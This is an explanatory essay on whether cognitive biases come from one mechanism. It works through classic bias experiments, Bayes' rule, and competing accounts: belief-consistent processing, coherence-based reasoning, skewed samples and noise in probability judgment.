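# Do cognitive biases share one underlying mechanism?

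## What a cognitive bias is and how the list grew

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard, such as accuracy, logic or probability theory. "Systematic" means that the errors lean the same way rather than varying at random, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy every morning. Examples include overconfidence, where people overestimate the accuracy of their own judgments, and the sunk cost fallacy, where they continue a hopeless project because they have already put money or time into it. Psychologists and economists have named about two hundred biases and studied most of them separately. They disagree about whether many of them come from one underlying process or from several.

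Two other words need keeping apart from "bias". A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. A mechanism is the process in the mind that produces a judgment, as distinct from the pattern of error it leaves. An example from eyesight shows the difference. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it, and this mostly works, because distant things do look blurrier. In haze, though, they tend to overestimate distances, and in very clear air they tend to underestimate them. "Blurry means far" is the heuristic, the misjudged distances are the biases, and the mechanism is whatever the visual system does to carry out the rule. (Note that one heuristic has left two opposite errors here, depending on the weather.)

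### How researchers show that a judgment is biased

Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, distinguishes two kinds of test. In one, the researcher scores people's answers against a known right answer. Suppose a slot machine pays out about one time in ten, and Julie has won on her first three plays. Her chance of winning the next play is still about one in ten. Someone who thinks a loss is now due has committed the gambler's fallacy.

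In the other kind of test, the researcher changes something that ought to make no difference and checks whether the answers change. To show the framing effect, for instance, experimenters describe the same decision to one group in terms of gains and to another in terms of losses. If the groups choose differently, the wording has influenced them, even though neither choice is wrong on its own. This method works when nobody knows the true value or none exists. But a difference between two groups shows a bias in the average and is weak evidence about any one member. Berthet warns that such comparisons can lead readers to assume that everyone has the bias to the same extent.

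Both tests rely on a standard that is often less obvious than it seems. Simon, a legal scholar, and Read, a psychologist, argue in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (2023) that the field has mostly relied on informal norms rather than formal logic. They identify three: conclusions should rest only on what is relevant to the task; the features of a task should stay the same unless something logically relevant bears on them; and reasoning should run from evidence to conclusion, never backwards.

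### Three heuristics and their demonstrations

The most famous examples come from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. According to Kahneman's Nobel lecture, their first joint article reported systematic errors in the casual statistical judgments of researchers who knew statistics well. Three years later, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics. They described three heuristics and argued that these are usually useful but sometimes lead to severe errors.

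*Adjustment and anchoring* means starting from an initial number and moving from it towards an answer, usually not far enough. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for an estimate. The group that saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that saw 65 gave 45. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. This experiment shows bias by both tests, because the order of the numbers affected the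 estimates when it should not have, and both medians were far too low.

*Availability* means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, subjects heard a list of well-known men and women and judged whether it held more men or more women. The men were more famous in some lists, and the women in others. For every list, subjects wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. The heuristic makes some sense, since people usually recall members of large classes more easily, but fame also makes names easier to recall, regardless of how many there are.

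*Representativeness* means judging how probable it is that something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. In the 1974 article's example, people judge that Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, is likely to be a librarian, although farmers are far more numerous. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) introduced a better-known example, Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright; she studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option. It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B)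 ≤ P(B), and breaking it in a direct comparison is called the conjunction fallacy.

The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore had 119 other students rate the likelihood of each statement on a nine-point scale, a format that gives no reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The error was less common in other versions. With the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% committed the fallacy. When students chose which statement to bet on, 56% picked the conjunction. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the conjunction higher on the rating scale. The size of this bias therefore depends a good deal on the format and on who is answering, but it persisted in all these versions.

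Evidence that resemblance lies behind it comes from a larger set of statements about Linda. One group's average ranking of the statements by probability correlated at 0.98 with another group's ranking by how well Linda fitted each one, so the two questions produced nearly the same answers. This supports the heuristic as an account of what information people use, but doesn't explain how the mind compares Linda with a stereotype.

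### Bayes' rule and the cab problem

Linda requires only that one probability not exceed another. Other demonstrations compare answers with a number, which comes from Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E it reads:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

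P(H) is the base rate, or how common the thing is before anyone looks at the particular case. The other terms give how often the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, applied the rule to a hit-and-run accident by a cab at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tested the witness under the same conditions, the witness identified each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

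P(Blue given the testimony) = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

If 100 cabs passed the witness, 15 Blue and 85 Green, the witness would correctly call 12 of the Blue ones "Blue" and mistakenly call 17 of the Green ones "Blue". Only 12 of those 29 reports would be right. So even after the testimony, the cab was more likely Green, assuming that every cab in the city was equally likely to be in the accident.

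The median and most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. People apparently ignore the 15%. Giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case is called base-rate neglect. People do have the idea of a base rate, though. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the witness from the story, almost everyone answered 15%. They also tried a version in which the two companies are the same size but Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, yet the median answer fell to 60%. They argued that a high accident rate suggests a cause, such as reckless Green drivers, and that people use base rates of this kind more readily than those that only reflect how many cabs there are.

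An earlier experiment, described in the 1974 article, tested for the same neglect without needing a correct answer for any single case. Subjects read short personality sketches and judged the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group learned that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers; the other learned the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "engineer" are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups had the same evidence, so whatever a sketch contained, the first group's odds should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times the second group's. Instead, the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

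### Why nobody can say how many biases there are

The list of biases has grown since the 1970s. *Towards a balanced social psychology* (Krueger and Funder, 2004) listed 42 types of bias in social judgment, by Simon and Read's count. In 2008 the psychologist Jonathan Baron listed 53 in judgment and decision-making. The Cognitive Bias Codex, compiled by Manoogian in 2016, has 188. The Wikipedia list had passed 200 by 2022, according to *We don’t have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, which argues that the standard of rationality is wrong.

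The counts of 42, 53, 188 and 200 don't form a growth curve, because the two shorter lists cover different fields and the Wikipedia page includes "effects" as well as biases. Still, Simon and Read's description of the field explains why lists get longer. Researchers have typically reported each bias in isolation, paying little attention to what it shares with similar biases, so they give new experimental results new names and seldom merge old ones.

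The 1974 article shows that the length of the list depends on what one counts. Tversky and Kahneman describe three heuristics but discuss errors under thirteen headings, including the illusion of validity (confidence that comes from a good fit between a description and a prediction, even if the description is flimsy) and illusory correlation (overestimating how often two things occur together).

Psychologists can also find two biases in one set of answers. Imagine an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour, either red or white, and one third are the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white; a second draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. If the urn was equally likely to be mostly red or mostly white, each red ball doubles the odds that it is mostly red and each white ball halves them. The first sample has three more reds than whites, which gives odds of 2³, or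 8 to 1. The second has four more, which gives 16 to 1. Yet most people feel that the first sample is stronger evidence for a mostly red urn, because 80% red looks more impressive than 60%. They also state odds much less extreme than the correct ones. The preference for the smaller sample is called insensitivity to sample size. Stating odds that are too moderate is called conservatism, which means changing a belief less than the evidence warrants. Tversky and Kahneman explain the first bias by saying that people attend to the proportion of red balls and ignore how many balls were drawn. They report the second as a further finding from problems of this type, without saying whether it has the same cause.

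A single name may also cover several processes. Tversky and Kahneman first explained base-rate neglect by representativeness. Steve resembles a librarian, so people ignore how much more common farmers are. But people also neglect base rates in the cab problem, which involves no stereotype, and in a question that Casscells and colleagues put to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly comes out positive in 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result is ill? Assuming that the test catches every real case, the answer is about 2%, because there are about 50 false positives for each true one. Almost half the respondents said 95%, and only 11 gave the right figure. Tversky and Kahneman accepted in 1981 that the neglect extends well beyond judgments by resemblance. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, who also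 studied the problem, thought the central question had become when and why people neglect base rates. The number of named biases is therefore weak evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

### What "one mechanism" could mean

People who say that many biases are "really the same thing" may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence for another. To separate the claims, it helps to use the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr, in his 1982 book *Vision*, said one can explain any information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the steps the system follows and the form in which it stores information. The implementational level covers its physical parts. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of addition by a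 procedure such as adding digits and carrying, which it carries out with metal wheels or circuits. Two registers can solve the same problem by different procedures, such as decimal and binary addition.

The weakest claim is that many biases fit one description, such as breaking one of Simon and Read's norms. Confirmation bias, where a prior belief affects how someone evaluates new evidence, and hindsight bias, where knowing the outcome affects how predictable it seems, both break the norm that reasoning should run from evidence to conclusion. This is a useful way to sort biases, but it does not yet explain them at any of Marr's levels. Biases that break the same norm may have different causes, just as malaria and influenza both cause fever.

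A stronger claim is that many biases follow from one computational principle. The Works in Progress essay gives an example from Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths. Ideally, someone facing an uncertain choice would weigh every possible outcome by its probability. There are usually far too many outcomes for that, so the mind has to sample a few. Lieder and colleagues showed that the best way to sample under this limit is to draw extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. The resulting bias looks a lot like availability, but it comes from making good use of limited computation. If one such principle held for dozens of biases, they would share a reason for existing, but they could still arise through separate processes, just as decimal and binary registers both add but do so in different ways.

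The strongest claim, made at the algorithmic level, is that the same mental process produces the biases. Simon and Read make this kind of claim about a process they call coherence-based reasoning. In their account, beliefs, pieces of evidence and possible conclusions form a network, with links marking which of them fit together and which conflict. The network settles into a state in which the winning conclusion and its support are strong and the rivals are weak. As it settles, the emerging conclusion changes how strong the evidence seems. Simon and Read use this process to explain confirmation bias, hindsight bias, the halo effect (where one good trait raises a person's other ratings) and several other biases, but they concede that no single framework could cover the whole catalogue.

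A single-mechanism account derives many named biases from one process and attributes their differences to the inputs or the task. A pluralist account holds that biases come from several processes that can vary independently. If one process produces two biases, interfering with it should change both, and people in whom it is unusually strong should tend to show both, provided the tasks give it similar material. Neither prediction follows merely from two biases fitting the same description. By these definitions, the 1974 article was a modest pluralist account, since it attributed the biases under its thirteen headings to three heuristics. Kahneman's later idea of attribute substitution, in which people unknowingly answer an easier question in place of a hard one, covers much of the same material, but it is unclear whether it describes a single process or only a resemblance among the biases.

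## The view that biases come from protecting existing beliefs

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, proposed that many biases usually listed separately from confirmation bias are the same bias applied to different beliefs. In their account, each of these biases combines a belief that nearly everyone holds, such as "I make correct assessments of the world", with belief-consistent information processing. This means seeking, interpreting and remembering information so that it fits what one already believes.

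On this view, a "belief" is any hypothesis about the world that a person either has an opinion on or is checking. It can be true or false, firm or tentative, and even impossible to test. Beliefs can bias how people process information at any stage. People look for the things they would expect to see if the belief were right. They readily accept evidence that supports it, look for flaws in evidence against it, and treat counterexamples as exceptions. Sometimes they bring about what they expected, as when someone who expects a stranger to be unfriendly behaves coldly and gets a cold reply.

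Oeberst and Imhoff trace 17 biases to six beliefs:

| Belief | Biases |
| --- | --- |
| My experience is a reasonable reference | Spotlight effect (overestimating how much others notice about oneself); illusion of transparency (overestimating how well others can see one's feelings); illusory transparency of intention (the same for what one means by an ambiguous remark); false consensus effect (overestimating how many people share one's opinions); social projection (judging others to be like oneself) |
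| I make correct assessments of the world | Bias blind spot (seeing bias mainly in other people); hostile media bias (partisans seeing news reports as slanted against their side) |
| I am good | Better-than-average effect; self-serving bias (taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures) |
| My group is a reasonable reference | Ethnocentric bias (giving one's own group precedence); in-group projection (treating one's own group as the typical case of a larger category) |
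| My group is good | In-group bias (seeing one's own group in a better light); ultimate attribution error (blaming circumstances for the group's bad behaviour but crediting its members for good behaviour, and the reverse for outsiders); linguistic intergroup bias (describing the group's good behaviour in more general terms than its bad behaviour, and the reverse for outsiders); intergroup sensitivity effect (taking criticism better from insiders) |
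| People's attributes, not their context, shape outcomes | Fundamental attribution error (explaining what others do by their character rather than their situation); outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) |

### Deriving three of the biases

The first example is the false consensus effect. Suppose Anna supports a four-day working week and has to estimate how many of her compatriots agree. She believes her own experience is a reasonable guide to other people's, so she starts from her own view. She then asks herself a slanted question, such as "Who else wants this?" rather than "What do people think about this?", and supporters come to mind. The arguments that convinced her seem likely to convince anyone, and she dismisses the opponents she remembers as special cases. She adjusts her estimate away from her own view, but not far enough. An opponent of the four-day week does the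 same starting from the opposite view, so the two give different estimates for the same population.

This sounds a lot like anchoring, and Oeberst and Imhoff admit that one could call it a reformulation. But they add that people anchor on themselves because they think their own experience is informative about others.

Explaining the bias blind spot requires one more assumption, that people don't trust other people's assessments as much as their own. If Anna believes that her assessments are correct, she must also believe that they are unbiased, and she has little reason to look for errors in them. She has no such conviction about the average person's assessments, so she expects other people to be biased more often than she is.

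Hostile media bias arises when partisans assume their own view is correct and compare it with a news report. Suppose a report on a border conflict implies a blame score of 5, on a scale from 0 (all on the other side) to 10 (all on ours). A partisan of our side puts the true figure at 2, and a partisan of the other side puts it at 8. Each assumes that their own figure is right, so each concludes that the report is off by three points in the enemy's favor. Oeberst and Imhoff note that the effect also turns up in representative samples and among people with little involvement in the issue.

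They describe these last two biases as "almost logical consequences" of the belief, which is both a strength and a problem. If the bias follows from the belief by ordinary logic, then the belief explains most of it, and selective searching and remembering explain little.

### Whether people need a motive

Psychologists often explain biases like these by saying that people want to think well of themselves and their groups. Oeberst and Imhoff accept that this desire can make any of the 17 biases worse, but they deny that it is necessary for holding the beliefs or for processing information in a way that favours those beliefs.

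They argue that people form these beliefs by generalizing from experience. Most everyday assessments are correct, such as expecting the keys to be where one left them or night to follow day. Mistakes often go uncorrected. Someone who overestimates how nervous they looked during a speech has no access to the audience's impressions, and when a court locks up a man it wrongly considers dangerous, nobody finds out that he would have done no harm. A person could therefore conclude "I make correct assessments" without wanting it to be true.

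Oeberst and Imhoff point to experiments in which people processed information in a biased way even though they had no stake in the answer. In 1978 Snyder and Swann asked participants to find out whether a stranger was an introvert or, in another condition, an extravert. The participants hadn't chosen the hypothesis and had no reason to care about it, but they still tended to search for information that would confirm it. Oeberst and Imhoff also cite evidence that people don't gain self-esteem from favouring their own group, as they should if they did it to gain self-esteem.

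Simon and Read find this insistence puzzling, because they think people plainly want to believe "I am good", "My group is good" and "I make correct assessments of the world". *‘Belief-Consistent Information Processing’ vs. ‘Coherence-Based Reasoning’* (2024), a preprint written for intelligence analysts, adds that being right is itself comforting, so any belief may come with a motive to protect it. The preprint also criticizes Oeberst and Imhoff for calling confirmation bias a basic fact of human nature without explaining why it is so common. The introvert experiment shows that people can search one-sidedly without a stake in the answer, but it is weak evidence about beliefs like "I am good", in which nearly everyone has a stake.

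### How this differs from Bayesian updating

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can also be slow to change their mind if they start out very confident. Oeberst and Imhoff distinguish this from belief-consistent processing because a Bayesian gives the same piece of evidence the same strength whatever they believed before. For example, a study that favours "no" by 3 to 1 divides anyone's odds for "yes" by 3, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 27. In belief-consistent processing, the person who started at 9 to 1 would also see the study as weaker than it is.

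The standard evidence is a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither finding always had the better method. Participants judged the study that agreed with them to be more convincing and better done, and they reported more extreme views at the end than at the start.

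Oeberst and Imhoff hold that rating the same method differently is incompatible with Bayesian updating. This seems too strong, because two perfect Bayesians can disagree about how good a source is. Suppose that half of all sources are always right, while the other half are right only half the time. Someone who is 90% sure that the death penalty deters hears from a source that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this source is always right drops from 50% to about 17%. For someone who is only 10% sure, it rises to about 64%. However, if they then hear an independent source say the opposite, both people return to their original beliefs about deterrence. Lord and colleagues' participants reported that they had moved further apart. In a set-up like this one, that is much harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule than the different ratings are.

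### What would count against the recipe

Oeberst and Imhoff state six hypotheses.

1. The biases share the recipe. Anything that gets people to search for information against the underlying belief should therefore reduce all of them. The main candidate is an instruction to "consider the opposite", which has reduced several other biases in separate experiments. Repeated failures of this instruction on the 17 biases would count against the account.
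2. Biases that rest on the same belief should correlate more strongly than biases that rest on different beliefs. Anna's false consensus effect should predict her spotlight effect better than it predicts her in-group bias.
3. People who are surer that they make correct assessments should show more of the other biases too, and shaking that confidence should reduce them. Oeberst and Imhoff compare this belief to a general factor, one statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many measures.
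4. Each successful act of biased processing should strengthen the belief that one makes correct assessments, because it seems to confirm what one thought. If showing one bias instead weakened the biases that follow from this belief, that would be strong evidence against them.
5. People who realize that they are processing information one-sidedly, and cannot justify it, should try to reduce the bias. They should succeed if they know how.
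6. People should favour a group they don't belong to just as much as their own, if they believe it to be equally good.

The sixth is the most distinctive, because in the usual theory, in-group bias depends on membership. The fifth is hard to reconcile with the rest. Oeberst and Imhoff explain it by saying that people are motivated to keep up an illusion of objectivity, so the explanation still relies on a motive. It also implies that the belief in one's own correctness should normally strengthen other biases, but restrain them once a person notices what they are doing. A fair test would have to determine in advance whether the participants have noticed.

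### Coherence-based reasoning

None of this explains how a belief changes the way people see the evidence, or why people sometimes give up a belief. Simon and Read's network, in which beliefs, evidence and conclusions adjust to each other, could explain both. Each item is a node, and feelings can be nodes too. A node's activation represents how strongly the person accepts it. Nodes raise or lower each other's activation through positive and negative links until the activations stop changing.

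Simon and Read illustrate this with a smudged three-letter word. The first and third letters could each be B or D, and the middle one could be E or F. Of the eight combinations, only BED is an English noun, so the letters lead the reader to BED, and the reader then sees the first smudge as a B and the third as a D. This backward influence of the word on its letters is very useful for reading. But the same kind of influence makes evidence look stronger when it fits a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is justified.

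A small invented network shows how this works with numbers. It has four nodes, with activations from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance):

- A, the person's attitude to the death penalty
- B, the belief that the death penalty deters crime
- F, the soundness of a study that found deterrence
- G, the soundness of a study that found none

Links of 0.5 join A to B and B to F, and a link of −0.5 joins B to G. The attitude stays fixed, because the person holds it firmly. Each study starts at 0.3, which is the credit it would get from a reader with no opinion on the subject. The other nodes then follow these rules:

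B = 0.5A + 0.5F − 0.5G

F = 0.3 + 0.5B

G = 0.3 − 0.5B

For a strong supporter, A = 0.8. At first the two studies cancel, so B = 0.4. That raises F to 0.5 and lowers G to 0.1. The studies then no longer cancel, so B rises to 0.6, which moves F to 0.6 and G to 0. Each round of changes is half the size of the one before, and the network settles at B = 0.8, F = 0.7 and G = −0.1. The supporter now thinks one study is strong and mildly rejects the other, although the two were equally good. Half of the final belief comes from the studies, which on their merits should have contributed nothing.

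Simon and Read measure a network's coherence by multiplying the two activations and the link's weight for each linked pair, then adding the results. Here coherence rises from 0 to 0.64. The negative link also raises coherence, because it joins a belief the person accepts to a study they reject.

Changing the starting values gives quite different outcomes:

| Prior attitude (A) | Study for: start → end | Study against: start → end | Final belief (B) |
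| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.3 → −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.7 → 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.7 → 0.9 | −0.4 |

In the second row, the opposing study is much better, but the reader's strong attitude lowers its rating until the two studies look equal. In the third row, the attitude is weak and is outweighed, so the distortion goes against it and the reader rates the supporting study lower than it deserves. In the last row, the reader has no prior attitude but still exaggerates the difference between the studies, from 0.4 to 0.8.

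Simon and Read ran a larger network of this kind for a death penalty supporter in the 1979 experiment. It settled at 0.72 for "the death penalty is an effective deterrent", 0.28 for "the friendly study is convincing" and −0.28 for the same judgment of the hostile study. This shows that the process can produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that people's minds work this way, since the researchers drew the links themselves and most networks with those links would settle in the same direction. The match is also imperfect, because a mirror-image network for opponents would have them approve of the study that agreed with them, but the real opponents were roughly neutral about it.

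### A murder trial with one changed witness

Experiments on "coherence shifts" are a better test. In these shifts, judgments of the evidence move towards the emerging conclusion. Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015), in *The Coherence Effect*, analysed the answers of 538 online participants, who first judged some short, unrelated stories. In one, a doctoral student discovers 40 minutes before a talk that she has left her poster at home, and the drive usually takes 45 minutes. Participants judged how likely it was that her husband could bring it in time.

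They then acted as jurors in the trial of Jason Wells, accused of murdering a security guard while stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The evidence raised the same questions as the stories. Jason's alibi, for instance, was that a manager at his firm saw him at his child's swim meet about 40 minutes after the crime, and the drive there usually takes 45 minutes. A fingerprint roughly matched his, and three days after the theft he had repaid a debt of $4,870 with money he said came from an innocent source. Participants' versions of the case differed only in whether the eyewitness who identified Jason was "absolutely certain" or "not certain at all".

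When the witness was unsure, 34.6% of participants voted guilty, compared with 60.9% when the witness was certain. That difference is reasonable, but the witness's certainty also changed how participants saw the rest of the evidence. Average agreement with the other incriminating items rose from −0.66 to 0.18 on a scale from −5 to 5, and agreement with the items in Jason's favour fell from 1.05 to 0.19. Participants with the certain witness were also angrier at Jason and felt less sympathy for him.

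People's answers to the four evidence questions also became correlated. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers to several questions rise and fall together, where a value near 0 means barely and 1 means perfectly. It was −0.03 in the unrelated stories and 0.75 in the trial.

Some of this could be sound reasoning. If a confident witness makes Jason's guilt more likely, an innocent source for his money becomes less likely. But for the alibi question, participants had to judge whether he could have reached the swim meet in time *if* he had committed the crime, and the witness's confidence has no bearing on that. Participants also changed their general beliefs between the stories and the trial, such as how much time a driver can save in evening traffic, and Jason's guilt seems irrelevant to traffic. The witness had only small effects on how participants judged the other evidence, though.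 Each shift was less than one point on an eleven-point scale, and the difference between the two witnesses accounted for about 3% of the variation in those answers.

Earlier experiments show how far the shifts can spread. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, had students rate the arguments in a company's libel suit against one of its shareholders, both before they saw the case and after they reached a verdict. In one version, some students learned that the shareholder had a history of ruining companies to buy them cheaply. This made them more likely to find against him, and also affected how they read the company's bylaws and how important they thought free speech on the internet was. The effect carried over into a second case, about employees' bonuses, which shared one argument with the first. Students who tried to recall their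 original ratings gave figures close to their new ones, so they apparently hadn't noticed the change.

Participants in these experiments had no opinion about Jason Wells or the shareholder beforehand. They formed a conclusion during the task, and it then distorted how they judged the evidence, as in the last row of the table. It is hard to describe this as protecting an existing belief.

### Is one account a special case of the other?

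Simon and Read thought that the two accounts could "coexist comfortably". Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, found this unsatisfactory, because psychologists might be using two names for much the same thing. They proposed that belief-consistent processing is a special case of coherence-based reasoning. In general, a belief and new information can each adjust to fit the other, but in the special case only the information adjusts.

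They expect this in two situations. The first is when the prior belief is strong, as the six fundamental beliefs should be, since people build them up over a lifetime. The stronger the belief, the more it should distort new information and the less it should change. They would count it against their view if the distortion did not depend on the strength of the belief.

The second situation involves a belief someone has just formed during the task, like the hypothesis about the introverted stranger. Such a belief should bias how the person processes information only if it doesn't conflict with their existing beliefs and clear evidence doesn't contradict it. The bias can still occur when the evidence is mixed. In a 2013 experiment by Engel and Glöckner, people assigned to act as prosecutor or defence counsel interpreted the same evidence in favour of their own side. Oeberst and colleagues would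 not expect this if the evidence had clearly pointed the other way from the start. They know of no study that has tested these specific conditions.

Oeberst and colleagues do mention one result that seems to contradict their account. In 2012 Hall and colleagues handed people their own questionnaire answers on political topics, after secretly reversing some of them. Participants then justified the reversed opinions, defending a belief that had just been planted instead of the one they already held. Oeberst and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been trying not to look confused, and that they had little at stake in the answers. That's plausible, but one could find a similar explanation for any result that didn't fit.

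The meaning of "strong" is also unclear. Researchers have measured how extreme a belief is, how confident people are in it or how committed they are to it, and a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found that such measures don't all have the same effect. Unless psychologists agree on one measure beforehand, they could always say that a belief people gave up wasn't strong in the relevant sense.

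The merger gives the first account a process but makes it somewhat less independent. If Oeberst and colleagues are right, the single mechanism is the settling of the network, and protecting a belief is just what happens when the network settles with one node that is hard to change.

### What the view leaves out

Nearly all of the 17 biases in Oeberst and Imhoff's 2023 article concern how people see themselves, other people or groups. The list is open-ended, and they suggest adding hindsight bias and stereotypes, but they explicitly say they don't deal with the heuristics that Tversky and Kahneman introduced. *One Bias to Rule Them All*, a blog post about the article, overstates their claim by presenting the article as showing that all cognitive biases come down to confirmation bias and a handful of beliefs.

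It is hard to see how the recipe could explain the classic demonstrations. People who saw the wheel of fortune stop at 65 did not already believe that 65% of African countries were in the United Nations. In the cab problem, people give too little weight to what they already know about the city's cabs, which is nearly the opposite of protecting a prior belief. Simon and Read's process covers more biases, including the halo effect. In a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, for example, students found a teacher's accent more irritating when he behaved coldly. But Simon and Read limit themselves to tasks in which people combine several considerations into one conclusion, and they set aside the question of where those considerations come from.

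Another worry is that six beliefs may amount to six causes. A single mechanism can take different inputs, so having six beliefs isn't a contradiction, but it leaves open how much the shared part explains. Each belief covers fewer than three of the 17 biases on average, and some of the beliefs nearly restate the bias. For example, saying that people favour their group because they believe it is good adds little unless someone measures the belief separately. The second and sixth hypotheses would help here because they predict things that aren't already in the list of biases.

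The shared part is also less unified than its name suggests. Searching for supporting evidence, judging it leniently and remembering it well are different activities, and a person might do one without the others. If they vary separately, "belief-consistent information processing" describes several processes rather than one. Oeberst and Imhoff respond to such worries by claiming only that a prior belief combined with this kind of processing is enough to predict that the biases exist, and that other factors may add to them or weaken them.

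### Skewed samples

A different line of research explains some biases without any prior belief or slanted processing. Suppose that half of a country supports a policy, but people mostly know others like themselves, so supporters make up 70% of a typical supporter's acquaintances and 30% of a typical opponent's. If everyone remembers and counts their acquaintances accurately, supporters will estimate national support at 70% and opponents will estimate it at 30%, which is the false consensus effect. Their only mistake is failing to correct for the fact that their acquaintances are an unrepresentative sample. Oeberst and Imhoff cite similar explanations of why people rate new or minority groups more negatively, including work by Fiedler and by Alves and colleagues.

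They first reply that these explanations start with a person who has no relevant beliefs, and they doubt that such people are common, because people form beliefs so readily. This misses part of the point, since the fair counters in the example would get the wrong answer whatever they believed about the policy. The second reply, which is reasonable, is that the two explanations may apply at different stages, with a skewed sample creating a belief and belief-consistent processing then maintaining it.

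Perhaps these people are acting on the belief "my experience is a reasonable reference", but then the belief alone would explain the bias, without any effort to protect it. If the bias comes from an unrepresentative sample, representative information should remove it, whereas people who are protecting a belief should discount that information. Oeberst and Imhoff themselves cite a 2012 study by Engelmann and Strobel in which the false consensus effect disappeared once representative information was readily available. At least in that study, people seem to have relied on their own experience only until they had better information.

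## The view that biases come from noise in otherwise correct reasoning

According to *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014), people estimate probabilities by a method that is correct in principle, but noise, or random variation in memory, perception or response, produces several well-known biases. Costello and Watts showed that noise shifts the average of people's answers as well as scattering them. Random mistakes in counting can therefore bias estimates even when the sample is perfectly representative.

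Suppose Aoife wonders how often it snows in Dublin. She recalls 100 days, 5 of them snowy, and has a 10% chance of misreading each memory, whether or not it snowed that day. On average, she correctly counts 4.5 of the snowy days and wrongly counts 9.5 of the other 95 as snowy, which gives an estimate of 14%. The estimate is too high because there are far more days without snow for her to misread.

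In general, if p is the true proportion and d is the probability of misreading a memory, then

average estimate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d = 0.1, people judge a 5% event to be 14% likely and a 90% event to be 82% likely, while a 50% event stays at 50%. This produces conservatism, because someone whose belief should rise from 50% to 90% only reaches 82%. In the urn problem, the correct odds were 8 to 1 for the smaller sample and 16 to 1 for the larger, and the same formula gives about 4 to 1 and 6 to 1. This explains why people state odds that are too moderate, but not why they think the smaller sample is stronger evidence, since the formula still gives the larger sample higher odds.

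The formula also explains why people's estimates for the parts of something tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole, which psychologists call subadditivity. Suppose three kinds of weather never occur on the same day and each has a probability of 20%. With d = 0.1, people's average estimates are 26% for each kind, or 78% in total, but only 58% for the chance of any of the three. The excess disappears when two possibilities cover everything. On average, people estimate a 30% chance of rain as 34% and the 70% chance of no rain as 66%, which still adds up to 100%. Experiments have found both patterns. Tversky and Koehler had explained the first by saying that naming the parts draws attention to them, but they needed a separate rule for the second.

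### How noise produces conjunction errors

In this model, the average estimate for "A and B" can't be higher than the average estimate for A, because the same formula applies to both, but individual estimates can still be in the wrong order. Suppose that 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 14% and 13.2%. If someone reads 100 memories for each question, each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the conjunction gets the higher estimate a little under 40% of the time. If the true figures were 50% and 10%, the averages would be 50% and 18%, and this would almost never happen.

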